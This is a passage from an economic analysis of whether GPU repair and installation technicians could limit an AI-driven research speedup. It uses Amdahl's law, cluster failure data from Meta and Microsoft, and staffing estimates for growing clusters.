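The weak-link argument would be very strong if repair had to grow along with research. If a company had 990 researchers and ten fully occupied technicians, and doubling the research meant doubling the repairs, AI could take over all the researchers' work without speeding up research at all. Retraining all 990 researchers as technicians would let research go at most 100 times faster.

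On a fixed cluster, though, repair does not have to grow. Once technicians have every server working, adding more technicians would not help, and better software gets more research out of the same servers. The formula also gives a very small gain from automating repairs. If technicians' wages are 0.33% of the value of the computing, as in the higher of the earlier estimates, infinitely productive repair robots would raise output by about 0.14% at σ = 0.3.

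Computing power for experiments is much more likely than repair to be a weak link. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, estimates how well AI companies can replace computing power with research labour. In the baseline version, the two are good substitutes, and an intelligence explosion could happen without more hardware. In a version that accounts for the growing computing needs of frontier experiments, σ (the elasticity of substitution) is close to zero, so extra AI researchers achieve little without more chips.

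Tadepalli leaves experiments out of the calculation and calls them one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Forethought discusses ways around this bottleneck, such as learning from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

Broken servers slow research by about the same amount in both versions of Whitfill and Wu's model. A cluster with 10% of its servers out of use can run 10% fewer AI researchers and 10% fewer experiments, so research slows by roughly 10% whether or not one can substitute for the other. The two versions differ on whether progress accelerates on fixed hardware. If it doesn't, the cause is a shortage of chips, and perfect repair could only add back the few per cent that were broken.

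### When repair could become a bottleneck

The fixed-cost result assumes that there are enough technicians. With half the number it needs, a cluster would shrink towards half its original size. If servers failed for good at 2% a month, the cluster would still have 89% of its servers after a year, so the company would have months to hire more technicians.

Technicians' low pay relative to the cost of the cluster is therefore a poor guide to how much damage their absence could do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues more generally that damaging one link in a chain can cause large losses. Jones is writing about the misuse of AI, but a long strike by a few dozen technicians, or a rule keeping them off the site, would have a similar effect.

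Repair could also become a growing burden if heavier use by AI made GPUs fail more often. Tyagi and colleagues note that intensive training can expose defects that factory tests would probably have missed. But a cluster that is already training a model has little room for heavier use. Meta's 32,000-GPU job, for example, made progress 95% to 97% of the time.

Microsoft's experience, reported in *SIGMA*, gives weak evidence that heavier use does not necessarily cause more failures. The share of the cluster's capacity that jobs used effectively rose from 12% in March 2025 to 94% in July, while the longest failure-free run of a large job more than tripled. But Microsoft also got better at screening out bad servers over this period, which could have hidden any harm from the heavier use.

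Even if failures did rise with research output, they might rise slowly. If each thousandfold increase in AI researchers doubled the failure rate, the first such increase would raise the number of technicians needed from 33 to 66. There is no evidence for this exact relationship, but the failure rate would have to rise far more steeply for repair to limit an explosion.

New software might also work best on a different network. If technicians moved the cables by hand, a cluster with 100,000 links would need about 8,300 hours of work, assuming five minutes per link. This would take the larger crew of 33 technicians 52 days, leaving them no time for repairs.

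AI researchers would have a strong incentive to adapt the software to the existing cables instead. Microsoft's team already did this for its new chips. They tried ways of splitting a model across just 16 chips, learned which suited the connections between them, and then searched a much smaller set of options on the full cluster. AI could do this kind of work much faster than people could rewire a building.

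### How much perfect repair would add

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the most that a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If a part takes up a share x of the total time and becomes n times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − x + x/n)

Salpekar and colleagues report that training on 32,000 GPUs loses 3–5% of its time to failures. If a cluster loses 4%, eliminating failures would make it about 4% faster (1/0.96). In Forethought's toy calculation, a 4% gain would bring the explosion forward by about ten days.

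At 100,000 GPUs, the possible gain is larger. Eliminating all the time lost to failures would make training 2.3 times as fast if the whole cluster had to restart after every failure, and 1.25 times as fast with Meta's newer method. But nearly all of this lost time comes from stopping and restarting, which faster technicians can't shorten. Software engineers can shorten it, and under software-only automation AI would do their work.

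Faster repair reduces only the number of servers waiting to be repaired. By the earlier estimates, these servers make up 0.2% to 0.6% of a large cluster if replacing one takes a day, and 1% to 3.5% if it takes five and a half days. Instant repair would therefore add between a fraction of a per cent and a few per cent to the cluster's output.

A new cluster has more to gain from repair. When Microsoft began operating its cluster, only 86% of the chips were available for work, and five months later about 98% were. That 14% increase in available computing power explains only a small part of the rise in effective use from 12% to 94%. Most of the rise came from making better use of working chips, although some of the early idleness may reflect how new the system was.

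### Waiting for parts

Amdahl's law also suggests that waiting for repairs could become a more serious limit as AI speeds up the rest of research. An AI system that does a month of human research in a day would still have to wait a day for a part to arrive. Suppose research projects spend 1% of their time waiting for repairs. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the projects finish 9.2 times as fast. If AI makes everything else 100 times as fast, they finish only 50 times as fast. However fast everything else gets, they can never finish more than 100 times as fast.

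Spare servers largely remove the wait for repairs, and the number a cluster needs does not depend on how fast research goes. A cluster that needs 120 spares today will still need 120 when the AI researchers running on it work ten times as fast.

Without spare servers, a job can spend most of its time waiting for repairs. Microsoft reports that on its new cluster, the typical large job ran for 2.67 hours before a failure, and users then had to wait a day or more for the faulty server to be repaired. With a one-day wait, such a job would make progress only about 10% of the time. Users responded by holding back spare capacity of their own, which Microsoft gives as the main reason about 5% of the cluster still went unused after improvements.

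Spares don't eliminate the time needed to restart a run. If a run stops for ten minutes after every failure, it loses the same share of its time however capable the AI researchers are. AI progress might make training runs shorter, though. Forethought suggests that if training became 30 times more efficient, a company could use part of the gain to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the rest to train a larger model. The shorter run would have a third as many failures but lose the same share of its time to them.

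Spares in the same building don't help when the whole building shuts down. A two-day cooling failure delays research by two days at any speed, but the delay matters more when progress is faster. By the tenth doubling in the toy calculation, a competitor whose cluster kept running could get nearly halfway to doubling its software's efficiency in those two days. A company in such a race would have more reason to spread its computing over several sites or keep more plumbers and electricians on call.

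### If the hardware grows

Treating the amount of repair work as fixed assumes a fixed stock of hardware, which even Forethought doesn't expect. One critic of Greenblatt and Mallen also doubts that software could speed ahead by itself. The critic points out that AI has progressed through growth in hardware, algorithms and spending together, and sees no reason for algorithms to start advancing much faster than the other two. If the critic is right, fast progress requires a lot of new hardware, which people have to install.

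New hardware also fails more often. In its first phase, Microsoft's cluster had about 3.4 disruptions a day per 1,000 chips, roughly 12 times the rate of interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The next table gives estimates of how many technicians a cluster would need when it reached 100,000 GPUs, if servers failed 12 times as often for their first two months and each took four hours of a technician's time to install. The estimates start from the lower figure of ten technicians for a cluster of fixed size.

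| Cluster doubles in size every | Servers under two months old | Technicians for repairs | Technicians for installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 months | 11% | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| 6 months | 21% | 33 | 39 | 72 |
| 3 months | 37% | 51 | 79 | 130 |

The four-hour figure is a guess, and the 12-fold failure rate is probably too high for most clusters, since Microsoft's chips were a new product and the two companies may have counted different things as failures. But a fast-growing cluster clearly needs more technicians than one that stays the same size. On these estimates, a cluster that doubles every three months needs about 13 times as many, and the number grows with the cluster, reaching about 1,300 at a million GPUs.

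The weak-link argument does apply here, because the physical work grows with the computing power. Faster AI research would make a company want chips sooner, so it would need the most technicians when delays mattered most. Hiring and training 1,300 people could take months. AI could help by directing less experienced workers, and it could quickly learn to handle the faults of new hardware. On Microsoft's cluster, the share of hardware failures from which jobs recovered without human help rose from 43% in March 2025 to 98% in July, though people still had to repair the machines.

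Other physical limits would probably constrain progress before a shortage of repair technicians did. Greenblatt and Mallen argue that using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its current trend would be slow, because new chip factories take a long time to build. It would also make AI developers dependent on other companies, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. They think developers would rather rely on software progress if they could, partly for this reason. A chip shortage would also ease the shortage of technicians, since there would be fewer new chips to install.

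Some economists expect automation to overcome its bottlenecks in time. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, the same economists acknowledge that their simplest calculations assume there are no bottlenecks. They argue that automating new tasks fast enough can make up for the bottlenecks. For a cluster, this would mean that robots learn to do repairs and installation before a shortage of technicians slows its growth, with people doing the work until then.
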